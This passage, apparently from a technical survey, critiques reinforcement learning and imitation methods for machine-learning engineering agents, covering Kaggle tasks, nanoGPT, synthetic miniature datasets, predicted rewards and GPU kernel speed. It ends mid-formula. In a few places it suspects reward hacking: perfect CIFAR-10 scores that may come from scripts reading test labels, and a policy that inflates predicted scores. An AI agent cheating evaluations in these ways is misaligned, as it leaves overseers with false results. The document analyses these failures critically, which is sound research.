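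Neither script would have done well in the competition. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) lists a log loss of 0.418 for the median human entrant and 0.293 for a bronze medal. More time does not necessarily lead to a good result. In *MLE-World* (2026), six agent set-ups with eight hours per attempt averaged between about the 40th and 55th percentiles on this task and won no medals.

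The 19.2% gain also reflects both the trained weights and the past scripts included in the prompts. Both versions keep an archive of up to 1,280 past scripts and put the top 128 into the next round of prompts, along with their scores and running times. RPG ranks the archive by relative reward, and the ordinary version ranks it by score. The RPG model therefore starts from faster scripts even before its weights have changed. Running a frozen model with each ranking would show how much of the gain comes from the archive.

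A comparison with a fixed penalty per second would also be useful. Without it, we can't tell whether RPG's method of estimating the penalty matters or whether almost any time penalty would have helped.

### Results on the nanoGPT speedrun

On the nanoGPT speedrun, Qwen3.5-4B wrote proposals for changing a training script, and a frozen frontier model, GPT-5.6 Terra, turned them into code. The archive started with past human entries, which Tian and Yang reran on their own eight A100 GPUs. GPT-5.6 Terra also voted three times on whether each new script broke the contest's rules, for example by changing the validation data.

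At the final time budget, the RPG version's loss was below the target of 3.28 by a margin 85.7% larger than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The percentage makes a small difference look large. Margins of 0.007 and 0.013, for example, would produce the same figure. The reward is capped at a margin of 0.03, and if neither version exceeded that, their losses differed by less than 0.014.

The two versions differed in their rewards as well as in how they treated time. RPG rewarded the reduction in loss from a starting point of 10, with bonuses for reaching the target and going below it. The ordinary version rewarded reaching the target quickly, with extra credit for a lower loss. The speedrun ranks entries only by time, so a lower loss at the same time budget does not directly improve an entry's rank.

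Tian and Yang's training was also very short, with only ten steps of 64 proposals each and two repetitions. Each attempt could occupy eight GPUs for up to 25 minutes. Ten steps leave little opportunity for the weights to change. Here too, the two versions ranked their archives differently.

One printed proposal combines loading data in the background, writing a faster GPU program for part of the optimizer, compiling only some of the model, and gradually raising the learning rate at the start. The first three were already among the prompt's examples of acceptable changes. The prompt also limited the proposal to a single change, which could not be an adjustment to the learning-rate warmup alone. The proposal is therefore weak evidence that the model that wrote it can judge for itself which experiments are worth running.

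RPG's running times also leave out the time the model spends writing. On the Kaggle tasks, RPG times only the script, although the model may write up to 2,500 tokens before a five-second script starts. *Timely Machine* counts both the model's writing time and the time its tools take. METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, proposes comparing humans and agents by the performance they reach at each level of total spending, including tokens, computing and human labor. It calls the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than agents the "expenditure horizon". For the nanoGPT speedrun, METR estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labor.

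## Training on several tasks and testing on unseen ones

Yang and colleagues, like Tian and Yang, trained a separate copy of their model for each competition, so their results cannot show whether training on one task helps with another. *ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) trained one model on nine machine learning tasks and tested it on ten others.

Liu and colleagues' agent works in MLAgentBench, an environment that gives it a working training script to improve. At each step it picks one action from a fixed list, such as reading a file, editing a script or running it. To make an edit, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, writes an instruction like "Change the learning rate from 1e-4 to 1e-5", and a second model changes the code. Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the second model when they collected their training data, and kept the same settings for testing. A model more than four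 times larger than the policy therefore does most of the programming, while the policy mainly chooses what to change.

### Varied examples, single decisions and one reward scale

Training starts with imitation because an untrained agent tends to keep proposing the same small edits, which leaves little variety for reinforcement learning to use. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini list at least 100 possible improvements to a starting script, then kept the ten that differed most in meaning. They put one to three of these ideas into the task description and let GPT-4o-mini work for up to 15 steps or 30 minutes. They then fine-tuned the policy to reproduce the resulting 10,000 attempts across the nine tasks.

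Reinforcement learning on whole attempts would be slow, because each one can include several training runs. Liu and colleagues use step-wise RL instead, which trains on single decisions. They took 10,000 states from GPT-4o-mini's attempts, where a state is the task description plus everything the agent has done and seen so far. The policy chooses one action from that state, receives a reward, and the rollout ends. The objective is

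$$J_{\text{step}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{e},\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[R(s,a)\right]$$

Here $d^{e}$ is the fixed distribution of states that GPT-4o-mini visited, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the states would come from the policy's own attempts. The training algorithm is PPO, and one pass through the states took about 39 updates. Liu and colleagues estimate that this stage cost $29, compared with $214 for GPT-4o-mini's attempts. Other groups save time by shrinking the datasets or by predicting an experiment's result without running it.

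The shortcut ignores everything that happens after the chosen action. If reading a file leads to a better edit two steps later, only the edit gets credit. The policy is also trained to recover only from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, not from its own. Liu and colleagues reply that once a policy can use the environment properly, the states it reaches change little during training.

The reward puts every outcome on one scale:

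$$R(s_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{invalid action or error} \\ 0 & \text{valid action that is not an edit, or a resource limit} \\ \dfrac{m_{t+1}-m_t}{m_{\text{best}}-m_{\text{init}}} & \text{edit that runs successfully} \end{cases}$$

Here $m_t$ and $m_{t+1}$ are the metric before and after the edit, $m_{\text{init}}$ is the starting script's score, and $m_{\text{best}}$ is the best human score. If the starting script has an accuracy of 50% and the best human entry has 90%, an edit that raises accuracy from 60% to 68% earns 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20. The formula also works for a loss, because an improvement makes both differences negative.

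The penalty for an error is five times the reward for such an improvement. If 20% of edits caused errors and the rest each received 0.20, the average reward for editing would be 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04, and the policy would get a higher reward by continuing to read files. Edits therefore have to become fairly reliable before this reward favors making them.

### Gains on the held-out tasks

Liu and colleagues measure the percentage improvement over the starting script, averaged over eight attempts. ML-Agent averaged 18.0% on three of its nine training tasks, 15.9% on the ten held-out tasks, and 16.4% across all 13. In MLAB, the scaffold that comes with MLAgentBench, untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 1.4% and GPT-5 averaged 18.1%.

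Two of the ten held-out tasks account for 79% of the total gain. ML-Agent improved by 72.9% at identifying individual whales in photographs and by 52.4% at cleaning up scanned documents. Its average gain on the other eight was 4.2%, and the median across all ten is only 1.8%. This is partly because gains are measured relative to the starting score, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.35 counts as 75%, while a script that starts with an area under the curve of 0.98 can gain at most about 2%. The document script must also have been easy to improve, since Qwen3-235B, a larger model with no such training, gained 62.6% on it in MLAB.

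The next table shows what happened when Liu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method.

| Version | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 18.0% | 15.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on whole attempts | 10.7% | 2.9% |
| Without the task-specific reward | 9.8% | −1.7% |
| Without fine-tuning on varied actions | −0.7% | −6.2% |

The version without the task-specific reward still penalized errors, but it used a binary reward instead of the scaled change in the metric. Its average on the held-out tasks was negative because of one tabular-data task, where the score fell by 25%. Without that task, the average would be about 0.9%, still far below the full method's.

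The whole-attempt version started from the same fine-tuned model and also received 39 updates. That is very little training for attempts with up to 15 steps, so the result favors step-wise RL when training is short but does not show which method would do better with much more training.

More training tasks also helped. Fine-tuning alone improved performance on held-out tasks by nearly zero, and reinforcement learning on three, six and nine tasks raised the gain to about 3%, 6% and 16%. The last three tasks added more than the first six combined. Because there is only one result for each number of tasks, that larger increase could come from the greater variety or from those three tasks in particular.

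Reinforcement learning worked poorly on other starting models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 13% on the training tasks but lost 12% on the held-out ones. The base version of Qwen got worse overall. A third model, fine-tuned on the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, never produced a valid action, so it had no successes to learn from. Liu and colleagues report the spread between attempts by the same trained model, not between separate training runs, so the error margins on all these results are uncertain.

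### How close the held-out tasks are

Most of the held-out tasks resemble something in the training set. Four of the nine training tasks are image classification, and so are three of the ten held-out tasks. The training set also includes scoring essays by English learners and diagnosing plant diseases from photographs, while the held-out set includes grading essays and identifying leaf species. The clearest exception is document cleaning, where the output is an image.

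Liu and colleagues tried five further tasks, including medical images, audio and financial time series. ML-Agent gained 8.5% on fashion recommendations and less than 1% on three others, but lost slightly on the medical images. These tasks may have left little room for improvement, since GPT-5 also gained less than 1% on three of them.

Every task, including the held-out ones, used the same list of actions and began with a working script. The held-out tasks therefore tested agents on new problems in a familiar setup.

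### Imitating successful attempts

Cai and Behl (2026), in *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, used imitation without reinforcement learning. They posted the paper in March 2026 and call the method ML-AutoResearch in the August revision. GPT-5 proposed machine learning topics, matched them to public datasets, and wrote the starting code and the evaluator for each task. It then attempted the tasks and repaired those that failed to run. This produced 555 working tasks from 1,000 topics.

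GPT-5 made 34,000 attempts on these tasks, and filtering reduced them to 17,000. Cai and Behl then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to reproduce the remaining attempts. The best of the filters they compared kept only attempts that beat the starting solution.

This kind of imitation resembles a policy gradient with simpler weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{teacher}}\left[w(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right], \qquad w(\tau) = 1 \text{ if the filter keeps } \tau,\ 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

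An attempt $\tau$ that barely beat the starting solution counts as much as one that beat it easily. A failed attempt has no effect, though it would count against the policy in reinforcement learning. But the attempts come from the teacher, so the student can learn methods it would never have written by itself.

Cai and Behl tested the models on MLGym, a benchmark of 13 tasks that range from image classification to simple games. Its combined score, AUP, puts the tasks' different metrics on one scale. Averaged over three evaluation seeds, AUP rose by 5.7% for the 4B model, 9.1% for the 8B model and 5.9% for the 14B model. The March version reported 9% and 12% for the two smaller models.

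The gains were smaller when Cai and Behl retrained the 8B and 14B models with three different seeds, with AUP rising by 4.4% and 4.0% respectively. The 8B model's increase was 0.039, about the same as the spread of 0.040 among the trained models. With Qwen3-32B instead of GPT-5 as the teacher for the attempts, the 8B model gained 3.0% on average, but its score rose from 1.58 to 1.75 on one evaluation seed, fell from 0.63 to 0.55 on another, and hardly changed on the third.

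The improvement in execution is much clearer. The untrained 8B model produced a valid result in 21 of 39 MLGym runs, and the trained one in 38. For the 14B model, valid results rose from 29 to 38. Untrained models often repeated the same useless edit until they ran out of turns, and training mostly stopped this. On the eight tasks where both 14B models always produced a valid result, the trained model scored better on five and worse on three.

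Some of the better scores are hard to believe. Cai and Behl list several accuracies of exactly 1.0000 on CIFAR-10 in tests of different filters, while even Zoph and Le's best network had an error of 3.65%. The main results for the 8B and 14B models, an average of 0.667 with a spread of 0.577, are also what two perfect runs and one failure would give. Small models are less likely to have written perfect classifiers than scripts that used the test labels or otherwise broke the evaluation. A filter that keeps whatever beats the starting solution would also keep any of the teacher's solutions that beat it by cheating.

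On MLAgentBench, the average normalized score rose from 0 to 0.101 for the 4B model, from 0.044 to 0.215 for the 8B model and from 0.126 to 0.420 for the 14B model. The results varied widely by seed. The trained 8B model scored 0.425, 0.219 and 0 in its three evaluations. The evidence is most convincing for the 14B model, which improved on all three seeds.

We can't tell from these numbers whether imitation or reinforcement learning works better, because the two papers used different models, teachers and measures. In ML-Agent, nearly all of the gain on held-out tasks came from reinforcement learning rather than imitation. But the teacher was GPT-4o-mini, and Liu and colleagues selected its ideas for variety and did not filter its attempts by success. A fairer test would compare fine-tuning on only the GPT-4o-mini edits that improved the metric with reinforcement learning from the same states.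 Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison on the pizza task, and reinforcement learning did better.

### Better choices or a familiar interface

An agent can do better on an unseen task because it chooses better experiments, or because it has learned to use the tools, avoid loops and submit in the right format. Testing it with a different interface helps to distinguish these explanations. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in five environments unrelated to machine learning research. After training on easy tasks in a simulated web shop, the model scored 60.1 points higher on the shop's hard tasks. A copy trained on household tasks gained 65.4 points on those tasks but only 3.1 points on average in the other four environments. Liu and colleagues' held-out tasks resemble the hard shopping tasks, because their content is new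 but the interface is the one used in training.

Imitation can also make a model dependent on its interface. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested software engineering models in several scaffolds on 500 real programming issues. One model, fine-tuned on attempts from the OpenHands scaffold, solved 49.7% of the issues in OpenHands and 20.4% in a minimal scaffold. Before fine-tuning, it solved 25.2% and 14.0%, so training added 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in the minimal scaffold. Another fine-tuned model did worse than its original version in one scaffold, which could not parse its command format. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) similarly reports that a 32B model fine-tuned for SWE-agent, the scaffold that MLGym uses, beat the original model inside that scaffold but not outside it.

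Liu and colleagues never change the interface, but their comparisons suggest that ML-Agent learned more than how to use it. The policy had already learned the action format from fine-tuning, with almost no gain on held-out tasks. With a binary reward, the interface and the penalty for errors stayed the same, but the held-out gain disappeared. The policy therefore seems to have learned something about which edits help from the size of each improvement.

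ML-Agent may still have learned something narrow. GPT-4o-mini wrote the starting scripts for both the training and held-out tasks, so the scripts may share weaknesses. The document-cleaning script, for example, made only five passes through the data. In one attempt that Liu and colleagues show, ML-Agent raised this to ten. A habit of training for longer would help on many such scripts without any understanding of the new problem. ML-Agent then cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value without adding more passes, and the error rose from 0.084 to 0.262. Liu and colleagues point out that it noticed and reversed the change. That shows useful persistence, but it doesn't show that the agent makes good first choices.

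ML-Agent's design would allow a sharper test, in which the trained and untrained policies start from the same held-out state and the same coding model carries out each policy's edit. Thangarajah and colleagues did something similar for software: they kept the scaffold and the coding model fixed and changed only the source of the plan. They found that the gain from better plans was larger than the losses they had seen between scaffolds.

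Cai and Behl check whether the content of the training tasks overlaps with that of the test tasks. No training task shares a run of eight words with a test task, and only 6 of the 555 are fairly similar in meaning to one. The tasks could still share datasets, because the prompt for generating training tasks gives CIFAR-10 and IMDb, a collection of film reviews, as examples, and both are in MLAgentBench. The check also does not test the effect of familiarity with the interface, which Cai and Behl accept may explain part of the MLGym gain. They cite the gain on MLAgentBench, which has different code and evaluators, as evidence that familiarity does not explain everything. But the untrained models scored at or near zero on MLAgentBench, so much of the gain there could come from getting experiments to run.

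In the AutoResearch test, the agent reads the training script of a small language model and proposes better settings. Cai and Behl report that the trained models consistently found better settings on the first try, with a 5% improvement in validation bits per byte, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. This is closer to a claim about judgment, because a good first proposal cannot come from trial and error on that script. The trained models may have read the script well, or they may have absorbed the settings that GPT-5 usually chooses. Testing them on scripts whose best settings are unusual would distinguish between these explanations.

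## Training on miniature datasets and on predicted results

ML-Agent avoided much of the computation that experiments require by training on single decisions. Two later projects trained on whole attempts but reduced the computation needed for each result. One shrank the datasets, and the other had a language model predict a script's score.

In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed scripts written by Gemini-2.5-Flash on 60 MLE-bench tasks, which average about 4 million data samples each. The scripts took an average of 196 seconds to run. Zhou and colleagues' own training has 100 updates, with four attempts per task and up to 20 turns per attempt. If each update covers 16 tasks, that allows up to 128,000 script runs, which would take 290 days of machine time at 196 seconds each. On miniature tasks, where a script averages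 14 seconds, the same number of runs would take 21 days.

Writing the scripts takes far fewer resources than running them. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can write many scripts at once on a GPU with little overhead, while each script needs its own sandbox and machine time to run.

### Generating miniature tasks

SandMLE, a method from Zhou and colleagues, generates new tasks for training. They rejected training on a small sample of each Kaggle dataset because this would change the test set and make the leaderboard's medal thresholds meaningless. SandMLE generates its tasks from 60 seed tasks in the medium, hard and development splits of MLE-bench, which leaves the 22 easy tasks (MLE-bench Lite) for testing.

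Language models build each task in four steps. The first step reduces the seed to an abstract description, such as an image classification problem with 23 very unequal classes, and leaves out what the images show. It then picks a new subject, adds a difficulty such as blur, and sets a hidden rule

$$l = f(z) + \epsilon$$

where $z$ stands for the features of a sample, $l$ is its label and $\epsilon$ is noise. In the second step, a model writes a script that generates 50 to 200 samples, labels them by the rule and runs some baseline methods to set the medal thresholds. The third step produces a grader and the fourth a task description.

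One seed competition to identify animal species in photographs became a task about road damage seen from a moving vehicle. The script draws 147 images of road surface, adds cracks and potholes, and blurs the later frames of each sequence more heavily. The labels depend on measurable properties such as contrast and the share of edge pixels.

Zhou and colleagues started with 1,200 task specifications. The data script worked for 1,119 of them, and 1,106 also got a working grader. A final check required the thresholds to become stricter from median to bronze to silver to gold. The gold threshold also had to beat a placeholder submission with random predictions. This left 912 tasks, 848 for training and 64 for validation. Because only gold has to beat the placeholder, random predictions could still clear the bronze threshold on some tasks.

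### A reward made of thresholds

The reward for an attempt is

$$r = 0.1\,f + 0.3\,I_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\,I_{\text{median}} + 0.2\,I_{\text{bronze}} + 0.2\,I_{\text{silver}} + 0.1\,I_{\text{gold}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of turns that use the required reasoning format, and each $I$ is 1 if the submission reaches that level and 0 otherwise. With perfect formatting, a valid submission below the median earns 0.4 and one that just reaches bronze earns 0.7. Two submissions between the same thresholds earn the same reward even if one scores higher, so the policy learns which method is better only when a threshold separates their scores.

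The small test sets add noise to the rewards. The prompt specifies a test set about a fifth the size of the training set, which would give the road task about 25 test images. For a classifier with 60% accuracy, the standard error on 25 images is about 10 percentage points. The road task is scored by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, but its silver and gold thresholds, 0.55 and 0.68, are not much further apart than that. This noise should partly average out over 848 tasks, but it can easily determine which of four attempts at one task gets the highest reward.

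The intermediate thresholds still helped. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only formatting and gold-medal scores, their largest model won medals on 3 of the 22 test tasks instead of 6.

### Methods that win on small datasets

A method that is more accurate than another with 100 training samples may be less accurate with 10,000. Suppose a linear model has an error of $0.20 + 2/n$ after training on $n$ samples, and a neural network has an error of $0.05 + 20/n$. The linear model has the lower error with 100 samples (22%, compared with 25% for the network), but with 10,000 its error is still about 20%, while the network's falls to about 5%. A policy trained only on the small version would learn to prefer the linear model.

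SandMLE's time limit could strengthen this preference. During training, a script may run for at most 90 seconds, and Zhou and colleagues leave any attempt that exceeds the limit out of the update, so the policy gets neither a penalty nor a reward for it. Nearly half of the tasks use images, and networks pretrained on photographs may help less when code has drawn those images than they would in a real competition.

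The check on the thresholds may work in the other direction. In the prompt's example, the silver threshold is a random forest's score and the bronze threshold is a linear regression's. On tasks that follow this example, the check discards any dataset where the linear regression scores better than the random forest.

### Results on full-size competitions

The most relevant evidence comes from testing the trained models on real competitions, with full datasets and up to four hours per script. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters in ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning, running code and reading the output. They also tested the two larger models in AIDE and AIRA, two search scaffolds they had not used in training. The table gives the number of MLE-bench Lite tasks, out of 22, before and after training.

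| Model and scaffold | Valid submission | Above human median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ReAct | 15 → 14 | 4 → 6 | 3 → 5 |
| 14B, ReAct | 16 → 17 | 4 → 6 | 4 → 5 |
| 30B, ReAct | 15 → 22 | 4 → 8 | 3 → 6 |
| 14B, AIDE | 22 → 22 | 8 → 9 | 6 → 7 |
| 14B, AIRA | 22 → 22 | 5 → 8 | 2 → 5 |
| 30B, AIDE | 21 → 22 | 4 → 4 | 3 → 3 |
| 30B, AIRA | 19 → 22 | 6 → 9 | 4 → 6 |

No medal count fell, so training on miniature datasets did not obviously hurt performance on large ones. But the gains are small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract reports medal rates 20.3% to 66.9% higher than those of models that imitated Claude-4.5-Sonnet's attempts on the seed tasks. The smallest of these gains is six medals instead of five, and the largest is five instead of three. The results appear to come from one attempt per task.

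The ReAct prompt also tells the agent to grade its submission with a scoring tool and keep refining it until the score is good enough. If the tool used the hidden test labels during the final evaluation, the ReAct results are not comparable with ordinary MLE-bench results. The comparison between trained and untrained models would still be fair, since both had the tool.

Some of the gains came without an increase in valid submissions. The 8B model beat the human median on two more tasks with one fewer valid submission, and the 14B model in AIRA won three more medals although all its submissions were already valid. Better choices of method could explain these gains. In AIRA, so could better execution, because the search can run for up to 24 hours and a policy that crashes less often gives it more working scripts to choose from.

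On 62 competitions from MLE-Dojo, better execution explains more of the improvement. The measure there is HumanRank, the share of the human leaderboard that a submission beats.

| Model and scaffold | Valid submissions | HumanRank | HumanRank per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, MLE-Agent | 27.4% → 40.3% | 9.62 → 12.55 | 35.1 → 31.1 |
| 30B, MLE-Agent | 71.0% → 83.9% | 29.12 → 38.56 | 41.0 → 46.0 |
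| 14B, AIDE | 74.2% → 75.8% | 37.73 → 37.86 | 50.8 → 49.9 |
| 30B, AIDE | 59.7% → 77.4% | 25.99 → 28.72 | 43.5 → 37.1 |

The last column divides HumanRank by the share of valid submissions, assuming that invalid ones count as zero. The reported improvement of 32.4% is for the 30B model in MLE-Agent, MLE-Dojo's own scaffold. If its additional valid submissions had only matched the quality of the earlier ones, HumanRank would still have risen to 34.4, and that rise is more than half of the actual gain. In the other three rows, the score per valid submission fell. This gives little sign that the models' choices improved, though it does not show that they got worse, because the newly valid tasks may have been harder.

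The MLE-Dojo results are better evidence that reinforcement learning carries over to new scaffolds. The models trained this way produced more valid submissions than the untrained models in both MLE-Agent and AIDE. The 30B model trained by imitation did slightly better than the untrained model in AIDE, but in MLE-Agent it produced valid submissions on 17.7% of tasks, compared with 71.0% for the untrained model. The training material also differed, since the imitation models saw attempts at only 60 tasks.

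Zhou and colleagues also had four well-known models compete on 64 of the synthetic tasks, and Claude-4.5-Sonnet won 92.9% of its comparisons. This shows that the tasks can separate strong agents from weak ones, but not that the best method on a miniature task would also be best on a large one. One could test that by generating the same task with 150 and with 150,000 samples, then comparing which methods the trained policy picks and which perform best at each size.

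### Predicting the score instead of running the script

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues use real competitions but run few of the scripts. In their method, World Model RL (WMRL), a frozen copy of the untrained agent predicts the result of running a script. The agent is Qwen3.5-4B or Qwen3.5-9B, and the predictor is always the same size as the agent, so the agent cannot be learning from a stronger model. The predictor, which has no special training, reads the task description, a list of the data files and their columns, and the agent's script.

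The predictor receives eight separate prompts, each about one aspect of the script. Seven are about whether it will run and write a valid file, for example whether the columns it uses exist and whether it will finish within 20 minutes. The eighth is about how good the solution is. A predicted failure caps the score. Otherwise, the quality rating determines the score.

In one attempt at a competition on toxic comments, the agent set the data folder to the literal text "DATA_DIR" instead of the path stored under that name. The predictor output the file-not-found error that Python would have printed. The agent reads such messages on its next turn as if the script had run. The predictor's prompt instructs it to assume that a script works unless it can point to a specific line that will fail, so it may miss subtler errors.

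### Correcting the predictions

The predicted score $\hat r$ of an attempt $\tau$ is the real score $r$ plus two kinds of error:

$$\hat r(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau)$$

The bias $b$ is systematic, and the noise $\xi$ averages to zero. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes a bias shared by every script in the group but not a bias toward a certain kind of script. If the predictor overrates large neural networks, the policy will learn to write them whether or not they work. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues' bound on the final error contains a term for this bias that does not shrink with more training.

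To limit the damage, WMRL also executes about 10% of the groups and compares the real scores with the predicted ones. It fits a curve that converts predictions into real scores and never slopes downward:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\ \text{non-decreasing}} \sum_j \left(f(\hat r_j) - r_j\right)^2$$

If scripts with a predicted score of 0.8 actually average 0.5, the curve maps 0.8 to 0.5. Training first fits the curve after 200 pairs of predicted and actual scores and refits it after every 64 more, so if the policy learns to raise its predicted scores without raising its actual ones, the curve should soon correct the predictions downward.

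But the curve depends only on the predicted score. If two scripts have the same predicted score of 0.8 and real scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the curve gives both about 0.5. It also cannot reverse a wrong ranking, so if the predictor consistently gives the worse of two methods the higher score, the curve can at best give both the same score. The proof that the bias disappears assumes that the predictor's systematic error only stretches or squeezes the scale of real scores, which excludes a predictor that gives higher scores to a worse kind of method.

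WMRL also gives executed groups more weight in the update when the corrected predictions are inaccurate. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues say that it then falls back toward ordinary GRPO, but it can do so only partly because they cap an executed group's weight at four times that of a predicted one. If one group in eight is executed, the real scores carry at most 4/11 (36%) of the total weight.

### Results on MLE-Dojo and DSBench

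Yang, Sarwar and colleagues took the 20 smallest suitable MLE-Dojo competitions in each of three categories: tables, text and images. They used the 15 smallest in each category for training and held out the other five for testing, except for one whose grader did not work. This left 45 training and 14 held-out competitions. Every held-out dataset is larger than any training dataset in its category, so the test also covers a modest increase in scale. One held-out task comes from the same series of toxic-comment competitions as a training task. The second test uses 60 DSBench tasks that do not overlap with the training tasks. DSBench, like MLE-Dojo, is a benchmark built on Kaggle competitions.

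Scores are average leaderboard percentiles over eight attempts per task, with real execution.

| Model and training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo, held-out | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | – | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| 4B, real execution | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| 4B, predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 |
| 4B, WMRL | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 |
| 9B, untrained | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| 9B, real execution | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
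| 9B, predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| 9B, WMRL | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

WMRL used about a third of the compute of real execution and scored 1.2 to 3.1 points higher. The reduction in compute is believable, but the higher scores are harder to explain, since real execution provides more accurate rewards for the same number of attempts. The predictor may give different scores to scripts that would all fail in reality, which would act as partial credit. The difference could also be due to chance, because the eight attempts per task come from one trained model, with no repeated training runs.

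The corrections helped more than adding real scores alone. Mixing in the executed groups without correction raised the 9B model's score on MLE-Dojo only from 16.1, with predictions alone, to 16.8. Adjusting the predicted scores raised it to 19.4, and adding the weights raised it to 21.6.

### What an untrained predictor can teach

Training on predictions alone produced 71% of the gain from real execution on MLE-Dojo at both model sizes, and 70% and 56% of the gain on DSBench. The policy therefore improved by learning from a model with no more knowledge than the policy had at the start. This is possible because checking a script for a missing column can be easier than writing a script without that mistake.

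Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove a limit on what such predictions can add. Let $X$ be the task and the candidate programs, $\eta_k$ the probability, given $X$, that program $k$ would score best if run, and $\pi_k$ the probability that the predictor picks it. The predictor's accuracy is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \pi_k(X)\,\eta_k(X)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \eta_k(X)\right]$$

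Suppose everything in the code and the task description implies that program A has a 70% chance of beating program B. A predictor that always picks A will be right 70% of the time, and more reasoning can't improve on that, because only running code provides new evidence.

WMRL's predictor is probably far below this limit when it judges quality. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B pairs of programs with known test scores, and it picked the better one 53.1% of the time with reasoning and 52.8% without. A selector of the same size, trained on the results of 5,000 such pairs, reached 79.4%. The code therefore contains much more information about which program will score higher than Qwen3.5-9B can use without such training.

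*MLE-World* reports similar results with a different model. A prompted DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly predicted the type of error, or the absence of one, for 57.2% of programs, compared with 34.2% for always guessing the task's most common outcome. It predicted validation scores much less accurately than a simple guess did, coming within 5% of the real score for 18.6% of programs, compared with 55.2% for guessing a typical score for the task.

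Together with the seven prompts about whether a script will run, these results suggest that WMRL's predictions mainly teach the policy to write scripts that run, and that much of what it learns about better methods comes from the executed groups. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues combine valid and invalid attempts in a single percentile, so their results can neither confirm this nor rule it out. It would help to know the share of valid submissions and the results of a training run without the prompt about quality. They also applied WMRL to robot control, but there the predictor receives images of what the robot did, so the experiment does not test whether a model can judge an attempt before it runs.

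An agent might learn more from a predictor trained on real results. After fine-tuning on about 500,000 past executions, the four-billion-parameter model in *MLE-World* correctly predicted the output of 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for prompted DeepSeek. On three tasks left out of the fine-tuning, it scored 53.3% and DeepSeek scored 42.1%. The accuracy of Lee and colleagues' selector also fell, to 71.5%, on pairs in which both programs were new, and they did not test it on pairs from new tasks. Both groups used their predictors to guide a search. Errors would matter more if a predictor supplied the reward, because training would keep moving the policy toward programs that the predictor overrates.

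## Training on the measured speed of GPU code

A GPU kernel is a function that a graphics processor runs on many pieces of data at once. It often finishes in milliseconds, so its real speed can be measured quickly, without the miniature datasets or predicted scores used when experiments take too much time or compute.

PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, normally runs a network as a series of kernels, about one per operation. Each kernel reads its input from the GPU's memory and writes its output back, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a network adds a constant to every number in a large array and then replaces the negative numbers with zero. Two separate kernels would each read and write the whole array. A single fused kernel would read and write it only once, so it could take about half the time.

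### Speed as a reward

The reward is usually based on the speedup, which is the running time of a baseline program divided by that of the new kernel. Speedup is continuous, so it differs even between a good kernel and a slightly better one. Training tasks are also easy to find, because any PyTorch program provides the correct output and nobody has to write a solution. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model combine up to five PyTorch operations at a time, which yielded 6,000 tasks after filtering. PyTorch runs each of them in 1 to 100 milliseconds. By comparison, the Kaggle scripts that Zhou and colleagues timed took 196 seconds on average.

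A typical reward comes from Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*:

$$R = \begin{cases} -3 & \text{if the program does not compile} \\ -2(1-p) & \text{if it passes only a share } p \text{ of the tests} \\ \text{clip}(\log_2 S,\,-0.5,\,4) - 0.5\,c & \text{if it passes all of them} \end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the speedup and $c$ is the standard deviation of the running time divided by its mean. A correct program that runs four times as fast as the baseline, with $c = 0.1$, earns 2 − 0.05 = 1.95. Each further doubling of speed adds 1 until the speedup reaches 16.

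The scale is flawed at the lower end because it can rank an incorrect program above a correct but slow one. A correct program that runs at half the baseline's speed earns at most −0.5, while a program that fails one of five tests earns −0.4. Mahmud and colleagues add a score for features of the code, such as how it accesses memory, but the flaw in the scale remains.

The size of a speedup depends on the baseline. PyTorch's default mode, called eager, runs operations one at a time. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, fuses operations automatically, so it is usually harder to beat. Kernels written by experts for production systems can be harder still.

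### Credit for earlier drafts

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, to rewrite PyTorch programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programming. The training used 180 KernelBench tasks from Level 1 (single operations) and Level 2 (short sequences of operations). A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch's eager mode, and an incorrect one scores zero.

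Engineers often reach a fast kernel by way of slow or broken drafts. During training, the model therefore writes four versions in a row and sees the test results and timing after each. The reward for version $t$ includes a discounted share of the later scores $S_i$:

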